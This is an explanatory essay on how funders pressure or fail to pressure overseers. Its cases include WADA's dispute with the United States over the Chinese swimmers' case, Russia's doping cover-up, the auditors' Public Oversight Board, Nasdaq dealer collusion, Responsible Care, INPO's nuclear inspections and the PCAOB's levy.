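Governments can also give more than they owe. Qatar, which hosts many international championships, granted WADA an extra $1.5 million for research on top of annual dues of just over $200,000, according to FrancsJeux's *Qatar provides additional funding to Lama*. There is no sign that Qatar wanted anything in return. Still, the gift was seven times the size of the dues, and a government can later withdraw voluntary funding because WADA has no claim to it.

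### The 23 Chinese swimmers

At a national meet in early January 2021, 23 Chinese swimmers tested positive for trimetazidine, a heart drug that may improve endurance. Investigators from China's Ministry of Public Security later found traces of the drug in the kitchen of the swimmers' hotel. China's national anti-doping agency concluded that the swimmers had unknowingly eaten contaminated food and that nobody had broken the rules. It did not suspend the swimmers or announce the positive tests.

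The agency told WADA about its decision in June 2021. WADA could have appealed to the Court of Arbitration for Sport, but its scientists thought the low concentrations of the drug were consistent with contamination, and outside lawyers advised against an appeal. World Aquatics, the swimming federation, did not appeal either. Eleven of the swimmers competed at the Tokyo Olympics that summer. According to the law firm Steptoe (2026), WADA did not tell its executive board about the case.

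*The New York Times* and ARD revealed the tests in April 2024. In its *Presentation of Facts Following WADA President's Reckless and Harmful Statements*, the US Anti-Doping Agency (USADA) accused WADA of letting China "sweep 23 positive tests under the carpet". WADA sued USADA for defamation and later dropped the case. USADA's chief executive, Travis Tygart, called the suit an "effort to suppress the truth", The Sports Examiner reported.

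The tennis agency also blamed contamination for Iga Świątek's positive test for the same drug, but it still suspended and banned her, and published the case. Świątek could identify the contaminated tablets, whereas nobody has explained how a prescription heart drug got into a hotel kitchen. But a shared source of contamination would explain why so many swimmers had small amounts of the drug in their bodies at the same time.

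WADA responded to the reports by hiring Eric Cottier, a former chief prosecutor of the Swiss canton of Vaud, to examine whether it had favoured China and whether its decision not to appeal was reasonable. Cottier found no sign of favouritism and judged the decision reasonable. He also recommended changes to WADA's procedures, and WADA set up a working group to carry them out.

Critics objected that WADA had chosen the reviewer and written his questions, which did not include where the drug came from. They also pointed out that Vaud is home to the International Olympic Committee and many sports federations. No evidence has emerged of interference like that in the UCI's Vrijman inquiry, and Cottier's conclusions may well be right. But WADA could hardly expect its critics to trust a review whose scope it had set.

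WADA has contested other contamination findings. Xinhua's *US sprinter Knighton loses appeal, four-year ban upheld* (2026) reports that Erriyon Knighton, an American, tested positive for a steroid in March 2024. A US tribunal accepted that he had eaten contaminated oxtail, and USADA did not appeal. WADA and World Athletics each appealed, and the Court of Arbitration for Sport banned him for four years. WADA announced in December 2026 that Switzerland's highest court had rejected his appeal.

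WADA pursued the US sprinter Knighton but left 23 Chinese swimmers alone. The evidence of contamination differed, so the two cases cannot settle whether WADA was biased. An American critic could still see a double standard, and a Chinese critic could reply that USADA had also accepted a convenient explanation from an American star. However, the decision in Knighton's case was much easier to challenge because it came from a tribunal and became public.

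### The United States stops paying

After threatening since 2020 to withhold its dues to WADA, the US government first withheld them in 2024, under President Biden, and has continued to do so under President Trump. An appropriations law that Trump signed on 3 February 2026 set aside $3.7 million for WADA, to be released only if an audit by outside anti-doping experts and independent auditors shows that WADA's governing bodies "are operating consistent with their duties".

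WADA refused the US demand. Bańka said that it already underwent enough audits and that contributions were unconditional, the Associated Press reported. WADA argued that chaos would follow if other governments set their own conditions, according to eNCA's *WADA shrugs off USA withholding dues*. WADA's existing checks include an annual audit by the accounting firm PwC and its own risk and audit committee. These do not fully meet the US demand, because a financial audit does not assess whether WADA handled a doping case properly.

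WADA also considered penalizing governments that withhold dues. In March 2026 its Executive Committee discussed a rule that could bar their officials from major events, even in their own countries. In principle, the rule could keep Trump out of the 2028 Los Angeles Olympics. A WADA spokesman said it would not apply to those Games, but the draft contained no such exemption, according to Pells (2026) in *The World Anti-Doping Agency wants to ban Trump and U.S. government officials*.

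The committee rejected the idea in 2024, when Rahul Gupta, then director of the White House drug policy office, was a member and led the opposition. The United States lost its seat at the start of 2025 because it had not paid. In March 2026 the committee postponed a decision, and WADA was still considering the rule at the end of November.

A bar on officials would substitute for an enforceable levy. The US Center for SafeSport can sue the American Olympic committee for late payment, but WADA has no practical way to force a government to pay through the courts. WADA removed fines from the proposal because of legal problems. WADA would also have to distinguish governments that refuse to pay from those that struggle to. Only 49% of African countries had paid their dues for 2025, according to an analysis that Pells cites. Russia says it has tried to pay but that sanctions have blocked its transfers.

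The International Olympic Committee, WADA's other main funder, has also put pressure on the United States. When it awarded the 2034 Winter Games to Utah in 2024, it insisted on a contract clause that would let it move the Games if the country did not fully respect WADA's "supreme authority". Utah's governor, Spencer Cox, said that accepting the clause was the only way to guarantee the Games.

The dispute was unresolved in early December 2026. The United States owed $11.4 million covering three years, and WADA's director general, Olivier Niggli, said the two sides had exchanged letters in the two weeks before the Kazakhstan meeting. Carveth (2026), in *WADA President Says Doping-Free Sport Does Not Exist*, reports that WADA's risk and audit committee now regards the agency's finances as its biggest risk. In February, Bańka had called WADA "financially very stable". Both messages suited WADA,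 because appearing stable weakens American leverage and warning of financial risk may persuade other governments to help.

Because of the missing US money, WADA cut some of the research funding it had planned to award in 2026, after leaving posts unfilled and limiting travel the year before. But its 2027 budget is 8.5% higher than the forecast for 2026, and part of the increase will go to intelligence and investigations. The United States has therefore harmed research it had not complained about and has not forced WADA to accept an audit.

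### Accountability or political pressure

Supporters of withholding US dues see it as one of the few ways to hold WADA to account. The US government could not dismiss WADA's president or order a new review of the swimmers' case, but it could stop paying. Both main American parties, not only Trump, support this. Tygart calls the dues voluntary and says that withholding them does not affect any athlete's right to compete. But he has a stake in the dispute, because WADA monitors his agency, USADA, and can appeal against its decisions.

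On the opposite reading, a powerful government is punishing a watchdog for a decision it disliked. If China stopped paying because WADA had appealed against a Chinese swimmer, American politicians would surely call it interference. WADA is also the backstop in American athletes' cases, as it was in Knighton's, and the US could withhold its dues over one of those too. US officials have also warned that they may lead other countries out of WADA's system, according to Athletics Illustrated.

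The American demand for an outside audit is more reasonable than the way the law enforces it. An outside audit could examine questions that WADA did not put to Cottier. But the law releases the money only if the audit's findings are favourable, which gives WADA a reason to prefer lenient auditors. It also lets one government decide whether the audit is good enough. Governments could instead commission regular audits together and pay their dues whatever the auditors found. WADA would then have less to fear from an honest report, and no single country could use the audit to pressure WADA.

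The United States has also lost some influence by withholding its dues. In September 2026 the Executive Committee, which had no American member, voted unanimously to limit the role of host countries' anti-doping agencies at the Olympics. Ma and Wang (2026) report in *WADA执委同意提高兴奋剂检查独立性*, written for the Chinese state news agency Xinhua, that the US drug policy office had learned of the plan only as an observer at a European meeting. The office had asked the president of the International Olympic Committee to intervene.

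### Testing the home team

The new rule addresses bias towards home athletes, which has little to do with dues. From 1 January 2027, the host country's national agency may not plan the tests or choose which athletes to test at the Olympic and Paralympic Games. Its staff will also face limits on taking samples from home athletes. The first Olympics under the rule will be in Los Angeles.

*WADA Discusses Need for Independent Testing at Major Events* (Frodyma, 2026) reported that USADA disagreed with the idea when WADA discussed it in June. WADA had set up a working group to study national agencies' independence, and the Olympics already used an independent process, so the timing may not be evidence of retaliation. The group wanted to make the independent process compulsory at other major events, according to *WADA to reinforce independence of anti-doping program at major events* (Xinhua, 2026).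 WADA eventually left that choice to the international federations after some of the parties it consulted raised concerns about cost and practicality.

The Australian government faced a conflict between winning medals and testing athletes for drugs long before this. It opened the Australian Institute of Sport in 1981, after the country had won no gold medals at the 1976 Olympics. The institute used public money both to train elite athletes and to test them, so a positive test would have embarrassed its own trainers and the government that funded it. In 1987 Australian television broadcast allegations that athletes at the institute were using banned drugs. A Senate committee investigated and recommended an independent testing body, which parliament created in 1990.

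That separation did not end political pressure. In 2012 Essendon, a leading Australian rules football club, ran a programme of injections for its players. The national agency, by then called the Australian Sports Anti-Doping Authority, began investigating with the league in February 2013. A federal election and the league's finals were both due that September. Aurora Andruska, then the agency's chief executive, later testified in court that the government had pressed for a quick end to the case.

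Pressure to finish a case quickly is different from pressure to drop it, although a rushed investigator may accept a deal or miss evidence. After a judge ruled in 2014 that the investigation was lawful, the agency brought cases against 34 players despite the government's impatience. The league's tribunal cleared them all in 2015. The agency did not appeal, but it helped WADA to do so. The final decision was made outside the country by the Court of Arbitration for Sport, which banned all 34 players for two years in January 2016.

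Russia's government interfered far more seriously. In two reports for WADA in 2016, Richard McLaren described a scheme separate from the payments to athletics officials. When the Moscow anti-doping laboratory found signs of a banned drug, it told the sports ministry. A deputy minister then decided whether to protect the athlete, and the laboratory reported protected athletes' samples as negative. At the 2014 Winter Olympics in Sochi, the security service helped staff replace incriminating urine samples with clean ones passed through a hole in the laboratory wall. McLaren concluded that more than 1,000 athletes were involved in or benefited from the cover-up.

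Lamine Diack needed bribes and a trusted adviser to delay cases in athletics, whereas the Russian ministry had a laboratory that followed its orders and a security service that could open supposedly tamper-proof bottles. State control therefore allowed a much larger cover-up than a federation could easily have organised. The main aim was national success, not sponsorship income.

WADA declared Russia's national anti-doping agency non-compliant in 2015 and reinstated it in 2018, after reforms that included a new head, Yury Ganus. WADA then discovered that someone had altered the Moscow laboratory's data before handing them over. Ganus publicly criticised the Russian authorities over this. In August 2020 the agency's founders, the Russian Olympic and Paralympic committees, dismissed him, citing financial irregularities that he denied. The reforms did not protect him because they left these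 committees with the power to dismiss the agency's head.

Outside supervision has since become harder. The agency still needs to regain its compliant status, and its current head, Veronika Loginova, said in September 2026 that WADA thought an on-site audit in Russia would be unsafe. The Pskov Information Agency's *WADA пока не готово приехать в Россию для проверки РУСАДА* (2026) also reports her saying that Russia has corrected all the faults the previous audit identified, but WADA cannot easily confirm this from abroad.

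The Australian and Russian agencies both depended on public money, but the Australian one had more protection. A court could examine the government's conduct in public, and the agency cooperated with WADA's appeal. In Russia, the ministry controlled the evidence before any outsider could see it. Separating anti-doping funding from funding for winning medals would help in either system, but it would not prevent interference by a minister who can give orders to the laboratory.

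WADA's rule for host countries removes only a small part of this conflict, because national agencies do most of their work away from the Games. They will still decide when to test many of their own country's medal contenders.

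## Where have industry-funded overseers failed?

The US government stopped paying WADA because it disliked one of WADA's decisions. In May 2000, American audit firms refused to pay their overseer for an investigation it had barely begun to plan. Industries have also disabled overseers without withholding money. Share dealers on Nasdaq kept funding their association but had so much influence over it that it did not police them. The American chemical industry ran a safety and environmental programme with no penalties for members who ignored it.

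### The auditors who would not pay

Auditors check companies' accounts for the benefit of investors, so US rules restrict them from owning shares in those companies. In the 1970s, after several large bankruptcies and foreign bribery scandals, Congress considered regulating auditors more closely. The profession's main body, the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants (AICPA), offered self-regulation instead. In 1977 it set up a section for firms that audit public companies, and a Public Oversight Board to oversee it. Member firms reviewed one another's quality controls and funded the board through their dues.

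In December 1999 the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal regulator of financial markets, asked the board to check whether firms were obeying the independence rules. A few weeks later the SEC announced that an investigation at PricewaterhouseCoopers (PwC) had found more than 8,000 violations. According to the business magazine CFO, the firm's employees or their relatives had investments in half of its audit clients. The board began planning special reviews of the eight largest firms.

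On 3 May 2000 the section's director, Brumbeloe (2000), wrote to the board that the section would "not approve nor authorize payment" for any invoice that included charges for the special reviews. The section would withhold payment until it and the board had determined that the reviews would take place and all parties had agreed on a work plan. The board's chairman, Charles Bowsher, had also asked for one firm to volunteer to help revise the plan, and the section put off that request too.

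The SEC's chairman, Arthur Levitt, called the refusal a serious setback for self-regulation. The profession's own magazine, the Journal of Accountancy, played it down. Its article *SEC Renews Push for More Oversight of Auditors* (2000) reported that the section said it had suspended the funding only temporarily, and that an AICPA official said it had since been "fully reinstated". Brumbeloe told CFO that he had meant to pause the work until everyone agreed on its scope, not to threaten the board.

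A funder may reasonably ask what an investigation will cover before paying for it, but the firms were claiming more than that, because the letter left open whether the reviews would happen at all. They also objected to the reviews themselves. KPMG's chairman, Stephen Butler, had told CFO in March that there was "absolutely no value" in going back over years of investments. The tennis review panel's later rule against striking out parts of a budget would have prevented a refusal like this one.

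Consulting Magazine's *Auditor Independence* reported that PwC's chief executive, James Schiro, urged the other firms to keep paying. But PwC had already been through an embarrassing investigation, so it had less to fear from another and something to gain if its rivals faced the same scrutiny.

### What the firms got in return

A month later the SEC settled with the five largest firms, known as the Big Five. Under the terms in the SEC's *All Big 5 Accounting Firms Agree To Participate in Voluntary Program* (2000), each firm would hire outside lawyers to oversee a search for improper investments over at least nine months, ending in March 2000. PwC could rely on its completed investigation. The firms would report what they found to the SEC and to their clients' audit committees. In exchange, SEC staff would not recommend enforcement action over most violations, unless the firm itself or a senior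 person on the audit had held the investment.

The board would now examine the firms' systems for preventing violations, but its public reports would not disclose any violations. In a letter to Bowsher that September, the SEC (2000) explained that its staff had negotiated the settlement because several firms and the AICPA had cut off the board's funding. The SEC also asked the board to report promptly if any firm objected to paying for the new work.

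The settlement had advantages for investors. Firms are more likely to admit violations if they do not expect punishment, and the SEC got an answer from all five without fighting them. But the firms avoided an investigation by their overseer, and lawyers they hired searched for past violations instead. "Fully reinstated" is misleading because the firms resumed paying after the SEC had agreed to a narrower task.

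The board did not complete even that. It asked the firms for documents in July 2001 and still did not have them by mid-January 2002. Negotiations over a confidentiality agreement also failed. The board was partly responsible for the delay, since it had begun preliminary work in November 2000, eight months before it requested the documents. After that, the firms could stall without withholding any money because the board had no power to compel them to produce documents.

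### Did the board control its own budget?

The Public Oversight Board's later account of its finances is hard to reconcile with these events. In its *Final Annual Report 2001* (2002), the board wrote that its independence was "assured by its power to set its own budget", among other powers. It made the same claim on its website, in *About the POB* (2003).

In 2000 the board had no effective control over its funding. It could draw up a budget, and the firms said they had paid whatever it asked for since 1977. But the money came from the section, whose executive committee set the dues, and the section could refuse to pay an invoice. Bowsher told a Senate committee in March 2002 that the firms controlled the board's funding through the section and had cut off the money to restrict the board's activities.

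GAO's *The Accounting Profession* (2002), a report by the investigative arm of Congress, gives the best account of the budget process. In August 2000, a panel convened by the board recommended that the board have sole authority over its budget and that the profession be required to pay. The charter that took effect in February 2001 did not grant this, and the board had to submit its budget to the section's executive committee for consultation. The board told GAO that this was largely what it had done before.

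The charter also added an annual ceiling of $5.2 million. The board said the AICPA and one or more of the five largest firms had developed the idea. The SEC's chief accountant at the time said Levitt accepted it to get the firms to sign.

The ceiling was more than 50% above the board's recurring costs, but special studies had brought the total for 2000 to within about $700,000 of it. An overseer that can pay for its routine work but not for an unexpected investigation is weakest when it has found something new. The charter did let the board ask for more, and it exempted the reviews agreed in June 2000 from the ceiling.

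Both the board and the panel thought publicity would protect the funding, because the firms would not want a quarrel over money in the newspapers. They were partly right. Levitt publicised the May letter within a week and the firms soon promised to pay again, but this did not restore the original reviews.

Some people close to the board thought critics exaggerated the problem. In Journal of Accountancy's *The Public Oversight Board* (2000), an insider insisted that the board had never lacked independence or been "hindered by special interests", and opposed giving it statutory powers. The board had sometimes spoken out on matters beyond its formal remit, which supported his view. But a board that is free to criticise its funders can still depend on them for the money to investigate.

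### The end of the board

The energy company Enron collapsed in December 2001, and its auditor, Arthur Andersen, came under suspicion. On 17 January 2002 Levitt's successor, Harvey Pitt, announced a plan for a new body to oversee auditors, which he had worked out with the AICPA and the Big Five without consulting the Public Oversight Board. Three days later the board voted unanimously to dissolve itself (Public Oversight Board, 2002). Pitt asked it to reconsider, but Bowsher (2002) replied that the board could no longer oversee the profession effectively and that appearing to do so would mislead the public.

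The board closed on 1 May 2002. It gave Pitt's plan as the immediate cause, and the refusal to pay, the stalled reviews and more than a year of argument over its charter as contributing causes. The SEC, which was supposed to be the backstop, bypassed the board and dealt directly with the firms.

Secure funding would not have fixed its other weaknesses. The profession's investigators could not compel testimony, and they postponed disciplinary proceedings, often for years, while lawsuits were in progress. Peer reviewers did not examine audits that were under investigation or in litigation. Bowsher told the senators that people had come to see these reviews as "back-scratching". Deloitte gave Andersen a favourable peer review around the start of 2002, after Enron had admitted that several years of its accounts were wrong.

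The special reviews would probably not have prevented Enron's collapse either, because they concerned auditors' investments rather than the quality of their audits. But the board's record hurt the case for self-regulation. When the SEC proposed its own reform that summer, it listed the board's "ineffectiveness" among its reasons (Federal Register, 2002). Congress then replaced the system with a statutory board.

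### The dealers who ran their own association

The National Association of Securities Dealers disciplined stockbrokers, and it also owned Nasdaq, a market on which many of them traded. Its most influential members included Nasdaq's market makers, dealers who quote a price at which they will buy a share and a slightly higher price at which they will sell it. Investors pay the difference, called the spread, to the market maker.

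William Christie and Paul Schultz's *Why Do NASDAQ Market Makers Avoid Odd-Eighth Quotes?* (1994) compared 100 heavily traded Nasdaq shares with similar shares on the New York and American stock exchanges. Nasdaq dealers then generally quoted prices in eighths of a dollar (12.5 cents). Traders on the exchanges used the full range of eighths, but dealers in 70 of the 100 Nasdaq shares, including Apple's, almost never quoted a price ending in one, three, five or seven eighths.

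If every dealer avoids odd eighths, the spread cannot fall below 25 cents. An investor who bought 1,000 shares and immediately sold them back at the dealers' quoted prices would lose at least $250, compared with $125 if the spread were an eighth of a dollar.

This pattern alone does not prove that the dealers had an agreement. Economists who defended them pointed out that brokers often sent orders to a favoured dealer who promised to match the best price any dealer quoted, so a dealer who narrowed the spread would win little new business. That could explain why spreads were wide, but it does not explain well why dealers avoided half of the available prices.

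The dealers' response to publicity made an innocent explanation even harder to believe. Newspapers reported the findings on 26 and 27 May 1994. On 27 May, dealers in Amgen, Cisco and Microsoft sharply increased their use of odd eighths, and average spreads in those shares fell by nearly half, as Christie, Jeffrey Harris and Schultz (1994) found in *Why Did NASDAQ Market Makers Stop Avoiding Odd-Eighth Quotes?* The same happened in Intel and Apple on the next trading day. The cost of dealing in these shares could hardly have halved so suddenly.

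The SEC's own investigation, published in August 1996 as the *Report Pursuant to Section 21(a) of the Securities Exchange Act of 1934 Regarding the NASD and the Nasdaq Market*, concluded that market makers had followed a pricing convention and put pressure on dealers who broke it. Investigators had recordings of traders' telephone calls. The NASD had known about the convention since at least 1990 but had not investigated it properly. It had also been lax in enforcing rules that required market makers to honour their quoted prices and report trades on time.

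The association was much stricter with firms the market makers disliked. These firms used Nasdaq's automatic system for small orders to trade against market makers who were slow to update their prices. The association worked hard to catch them breaking the system's rules. It evidently had the staff and powers to enforce rules, but its market makers had too much influence over which ones it enforced.

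Dealers sat on the committees that shaped the association's rules and disciplinary work, so they had no need to threaten its income. Funding therefore played little part in this failure. Lax enforcement also raised the members' profits at their customers' expense, as in DeMarzo, Fishman and Hagerty's model of a self-regulator. Two academics exposed the practice using a database of prices.

The association accepted a censure without admitting or denying the SEC's findings and promised to spend an extra $100 million on enforcement over five years. The dealers separately paid about $1 billion to settle investors' lawsuits.

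### From the dealers' association to FINRA

In 1995, a committee led by former senator Warren Rudman recommended that the National Association of Securities Dealers (NASD) separate its regulatory work from its market, Nasdaq. In 1996, the NASD moved that work into a subsidiary and gave people from outside the industry more seats on its boards. It began selling Nasdaq in stages in 2000. In 2007, it combined with the regulatory arm of the New York Stock Exchange to form the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA).

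FINRA still gets most of its money from the firms it polices, but it no longer owns a stock exchange, and its public board members must outnumber those from the industry. It can punish well-known members. In 2021 it ordered the trading app Robinhood to pay about $70 million in fines and compensation, its largest penalty until then.

Even after these reforms, FINRA's inspectors missed two enormous frauds, those of Bernard Madoff and Allen Stanford. In 2009 FINRA asked a committee to examine why. The committee, chaired by Charles Bowsher, formerly of the Public Oversight Board, found that FINRA and its predecessor had received credible warnings about Stanford from at least five sources between 2003 and 2005. Poor communication and doubts about the association's legal authority over Stanford's products seem to have mattered more than favouritism.

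Critics disagree about whether FINRA is too weak or too strong. *The Market for Financial Adviser Misconduct* (Egan, Matvos and Seru, 2019) found that about 7% of American financial advisers had a record of misconduct. Those advisers were five times as likely as the average adviser to commit new misconduct. About half of advisers lost their jobs after misconduct, but 44% of those who did found new ones in the industry within a year. The paper's definition of misconduct includes some settled customer complaints, so a few of these advisers may have done nothing wrong.

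Investors' lawyers have also objected that brokers can too easily have complaints erased from FINRA's public database. *Deleting Misconduct* (Colleen Honigsberg and Matthew Jacob, 2021) found that brokers who had erased a complaint were more than three times as likely as the average broker to commit new misconduct.

FINRA has responded by changing its rules. Since 2022 it has been able to make firms with unusually bad records set money aside or accept other restrictions. Since October 2023, most brokers who ask arbitrators to erase a complaint have needed a unanimous decision from three specially qualified arbitrators, and state regulators can oppose the request. These are improvements, though FINRA introduced them years after critics identified the problems.

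Some of FINRA's members argue that a private body should not have so much power over them. Alpine Securities, a brokerage that FINRA tried to expel, challenged FINRA's authority as unconstitutional. FINRA replied that it is a private organisation working under the SEC's supervision. In November 2024 a federal appeals court ruled, at a preliminary stage, that FINRA probably could not expel Alpine before the SEC had reviewed the decision. The court left the rest of FINRA's enforcement powers in place for the time being.

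FINRA also keeps the fines it collects, which could tempt it to punish too much. It says it does not consider fines when it sets employees' pay, and it publishes how it spends the fines. Critics of the old association worried that it punished too little.

### Responsible Care

In December 1984 a gas leak at a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. The plant belonged to the Indian subsidiary of Union Carbide, an American company, and the disaster damaged the reputation of the whole chemical industry. In 1988 the industry's American trade association, then called the Chemical Manufacturers Association, adopted a Canadian programme named Responsible Care and required all its members to join.

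Members promised to follow codes on pollution, accident prevention, transport and other matters. The codes set out what companies should manage but did not require them to reduce pollution by any fixed amount. Members assessed their own progress and reported it to the association. The association could expel companies that did not comply, but it expelled none in the programme's first decade.

In *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000), Andrew King and Michael Lenox tested whether the programme made its members pollute less. They used federal data on toxic releases from about 3,600 plants owned by about 1,500 chemical companies between 1987 and 1996. They compared members with companies outside the trade association, and so outside the programme.

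King and Lenox weighted each release by its toxicity, because some chemicals are far more dangerous than others. They also compared each plant's releases with what they would expect from its size and line of business, because big plants usually pollute more than small ones. They then looked at how fast companies improved.

Members polluted more than comparable companies when the programme began. Pollution then fell across the industry, but members did not improve faster than non-members, and some results suggested they improved more slowly. Without the comparison to non-members, an association could have presented its members' falling emissions as a success.

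King and Lenox attributed the result to the lack of explicit sanctions, which let companies join, benefit from the programme's good name and do little. *Industry Self-Regulation and Adverse Selection* (Lenox and Jennifer Nash, 2003) compared four trade associations' programmes and found signs that weak enforcement also affected who joined. Responsible Care attracted relatively dirty companies, while a forestry programme that expelled members attracted relatively clean ones.

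Companies did not join the programme at random. Members were larger and better known, and they may have had problems that were harder to fix, which could make the programme look less effective than it was. Shanti Gamper-Rabindran and Stephen Finger (2013) tried to account for this in *Does Industry Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, using data from 1988 to 2001. Their estimate was worse for the programme, with membership raising a plant's toxicity-weighted air pollution by about 16% compared with similar plants outside it.

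But the same two researchers estimated in *Testing the Effects of Self-Regulation on Industrial Accidents* (2013) that Responsible Care reduced the likelihood of accidents by about 69%, or roughly three fewer accidents a year for every 100 plants. This may be because an explosion is expensive for the company, whereas neighbours suffer much of the harm from routine pollution. Companies may have followed the advice that served their own interests even though nobody would punish them for ignoring it. Self-regulation without penalties can evidently spread good practice, but it is much less useful where members profit from breaking the rules.

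The association, now called the American Chemistry Council, later replaced the old codes with a management system and made members publish performance data. From the mid-2000s it also required members to have outside auditors certify the system, instead of declaring their own compliance. A company that refuses certification risks losing its membership.

The pollution studies by King and Lenox and by Gamper-Rabindran and Finger use data from before this change, so they cannot show whether certification works. Certification does correct one fault King and Lenox identified, because an outsider now checks the company's claims. But the certifier mainly examines whether the company has a proper system for managing its risks, and a plant with such a system can still pollute heavily. The company also chooses and pays its certifier, so a strict certifier could lose business to a more lenient one.

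## Why have some industry-funded overseers been able to discipline their members?

The American nuclear industry set up its own overseer nine years before the chemical industry adopted Responsible Care. It too is funded by members' dues and has no legal powers, but it once helped to force out the top executives of a large utility. Audit regulation in the United States and two British bodies, one for advertising and one for newspapers, offer further clues about why some overseers are stricter than others.

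### The nuclear industry's inspectors

In March 1979, a reactor core partly melted at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. A presidential commission urged nuclear companies to police themselves as well as obey the government, and that December they founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). INPO has little formal independence from the companies. According to its *Convention on Nuclear Safety Report* (2007), utility executives fill its board, approve the dues and elect its president.

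Even so, its inspections are thorough. *Changing Business as Usual*, a chapter of the official US report on the 2010 Deepwater Horizon oil spill, describes how they worked at that time. Every two years, a team of about 20 studied each plant's data for two weeks and then spent two weeks at the plant. A third of the team were permanent staff, another third were on loan from utilities for 18 to 24 months, and the rest came from other companies for that one visit. INPO matched the industry's salaries, so its staff knew as much about running a reactor as the people they inspected.

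INPO rates each plant from 1 (best) to 5. Once a year its president gathers the utilities' chief executives in a private room and shows them every plant's rating. Anyone whose plant has a 4 must explain why on the spot. The only outsider that sees the ratings is the utilities' mutual insurer, which charges well-rated plants less. A utility that left INPO would probably lose its insurance. If a member ignores INPO's findings, INPO can bypass its chief executive and go to the board, and as a last resort suspend its membership. As of 2007, INPO had never needed to suspend a member.

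INPO works alongside the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal agency that licenses reactors and can shut them down. INPO tells the NRC if it finds serious problems at a plant.

Joseph Rees, in *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), traced the nuclear industry's change of attitude to a belief that a disaster at one plant would hurt every owner. The blogger Devanney stresses that federal law makes all reactor owners help pay for a major accident at any plant. But in 1979 each owner's share was at most $5 million per reactor, so owners probably had more to fear from the public and politicians, who could have closed well-run plants as well as bad ones.

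Despite that fear, some members challenged INPO during its first five years, according to Wallace (2011), and senior executives responded by giving it more authority.

### Peach Bottom

INPO's best-known success was at the Philadelphia Electric Company's Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania. INPO's inspectors found declining standards there in December 1984, and a year later they gave the plant a rating of 5. INPO's president, Zack Pate, met the utility's leaders privately, and INPO sent another team to check on progress. The rating improved from 5 to 4 in November 1986, and the reactors kept running throughout this period.

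The NRC ordered them to shut down on 31 March 1987. *Changing Business as Usual* credits INPO's concerns with prompting the order, but documents from the time point to a different cause. Stello (1988), in *Proposed Enforcement Actions Against Philadelphia Electric Company*, told the NRC's commissioners that the agency issued the order after it received information that month about operators sleeping in the control room. Pate later wrote that the informants were six General Electric engineers, whom the utility had hired to make its operators more professional. They had gone to the utility's managers first, without success.

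INPO had more effect after the shutdown. The utility blamed the plant's staff, but Pate told a committee of the company's board that the trouble started at head office. When he asked to see the utility's internal investigation, the chief operating officer resisted before giving way. The file contained about seven inches of interview records, in which witnesses described operators playing video games and having rubber-band fights in the control room, and one occasion when everyone there was asleep.

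In January 1988 Pate wrote to the board committee that the operators' behaviour was "an embarrassment to the industry and to the nation", and that nobody at head office seemed to have been held accountable for it. He asked the chief executive to send copies of the letter to the insurer, the plant's co-owners and the NRC. Austin, the utility's president and one of the executives Pate criticised, forwarded the letter to the NRC on 29 January and accepted responsibility (Austin, 1988). He resigned on 3 February, according to the campaign group Three Mile Island Alert. Philadelphia Electric Company (1988) then announced that the chief executive, James Everett, would retire in April but remain on the board. Everett left the board that October, the Los Angeles Times (1988) reported.

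Rees treats the affair as proof of INPO's power, and the utility's dues clearly did not buy it lenient treatment. But INPO had known about the plant's problems for more than two years, and private pressure had not fixed them. The board listened only after the NRC had closed both reactors. The NRC had also rejected the utility's attempt to blame the operators, so the departures were not due to INPO alone.

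### Secret ratings

INPO argues that secrecy makes its inspections work. Its officials told GAO that if INPO's reports were public, staff would speak less freely and utilities would defend themselves instead of trying to improve (*NRC's Relationship With the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations*, 1991). In 1992, a federal appeals court ruled that the NRC could keep INPO's reports on incidents confidential.

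But residents near Peach Bottom could have benefited from knowing about a 5 rating. The secrecy also affected what the NRC published. GAO found that in about 12 cases over two years, the NRC did not issue a public safety notice because INPO had already warned the industry. One case concerned badly adjusted relief valves at three plants. GAO recommended that the NRC publish its notices regardless. In 1982 the NRC also cut back one kind of inspection because INPO was doing similar ones.

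The Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group, has accused both INPO and the NRC of inspecting some plants too leniently and asked whether INPO can be impartial when the industry pays for it. Both overseers failed to catch a hole the size of a football that acid had eaten into the reactor's steel lid at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio before workers discovered it in 2002.

The industry's overall record improved. INPO reports that the typical plant produced 63% of its maximum output in the early 1980s and more than 91% by 2007, while automatic emergency shutdowns fell from six a year to none at most plants. But every utility joined INPO, so researchers can't compare members with non-members, as they could for Responsible Care. The NRC also tightened its rules after Three Mile Island, and *Deregulation, Consolidation, and Efficiency* (Lucas Davis and Catherine Wolfram, 2012) also linked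 deregulation and mergers to a 10% rise in nuclear plants' operating performance. Ellis, a former president of INPO, called self-regulation "not perfect and not sufficient".

New companies may not feel bound to the old ones. Camacho (2026), in *A critical moment for the nuclear safety policeman*, reported in April that only one of nine companies in a federal programme for new reactors had joined INPO's scheme for suppliers. One of the others, Aalo Atomics, said it was too early to commit. Most of these companies had nothing running yet, so they may still join. The NRC's chair, Ho Nieh, was defending plans for fewer government inspections by citing the industry's strong safety culture. Cutting inspections is risky if INPO's influence depends partly on the NRC, as it seems to have done at Peach Bottom.

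### A levy that companies cannot refuse

Audit firms cut off their overseer's money in 2000. After Enron collapsed, Congress created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) in 2002. Audit firms must register with it and let it inspect their work, and it can fine or ban them.

The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board gets very little of its money from the audit firms it inspects. Most comes from a levy on stockbrokers and public companies, with each company charged roughly in proportion to its market value. An auditor may not give a company a clean opinion while the company owes any of the levy, so refusing to pay would seriously harm the company.

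The SEC must still approve the PCAOB's budget. According to the SEC's *Order Approving Public Company Accounting Oversight Board Budget* (2026), the SEC gives the PCAOB guidance in advance, comments on a draft and then approves or rejects the final version. The PCAOB cannot spend outside the approved budget.

Several studies suggest that inspections by the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board improved audits. In *The Effect of SOX on Small Auditor Exits and Audit Quality*, Mark DeFond and Clive Lennox (2011) found that more than 600 small audit firms stopped auditing public companies after the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002. The firms that left were worse than those that stayed, judging by their inspection or peer review reports and whether they had avoided inspections. The new auditors of their former clients were more likely than the old ones to warn that a client might go out of business.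 However, the law changed many things at once, and some firms may have left because of the paperwork.

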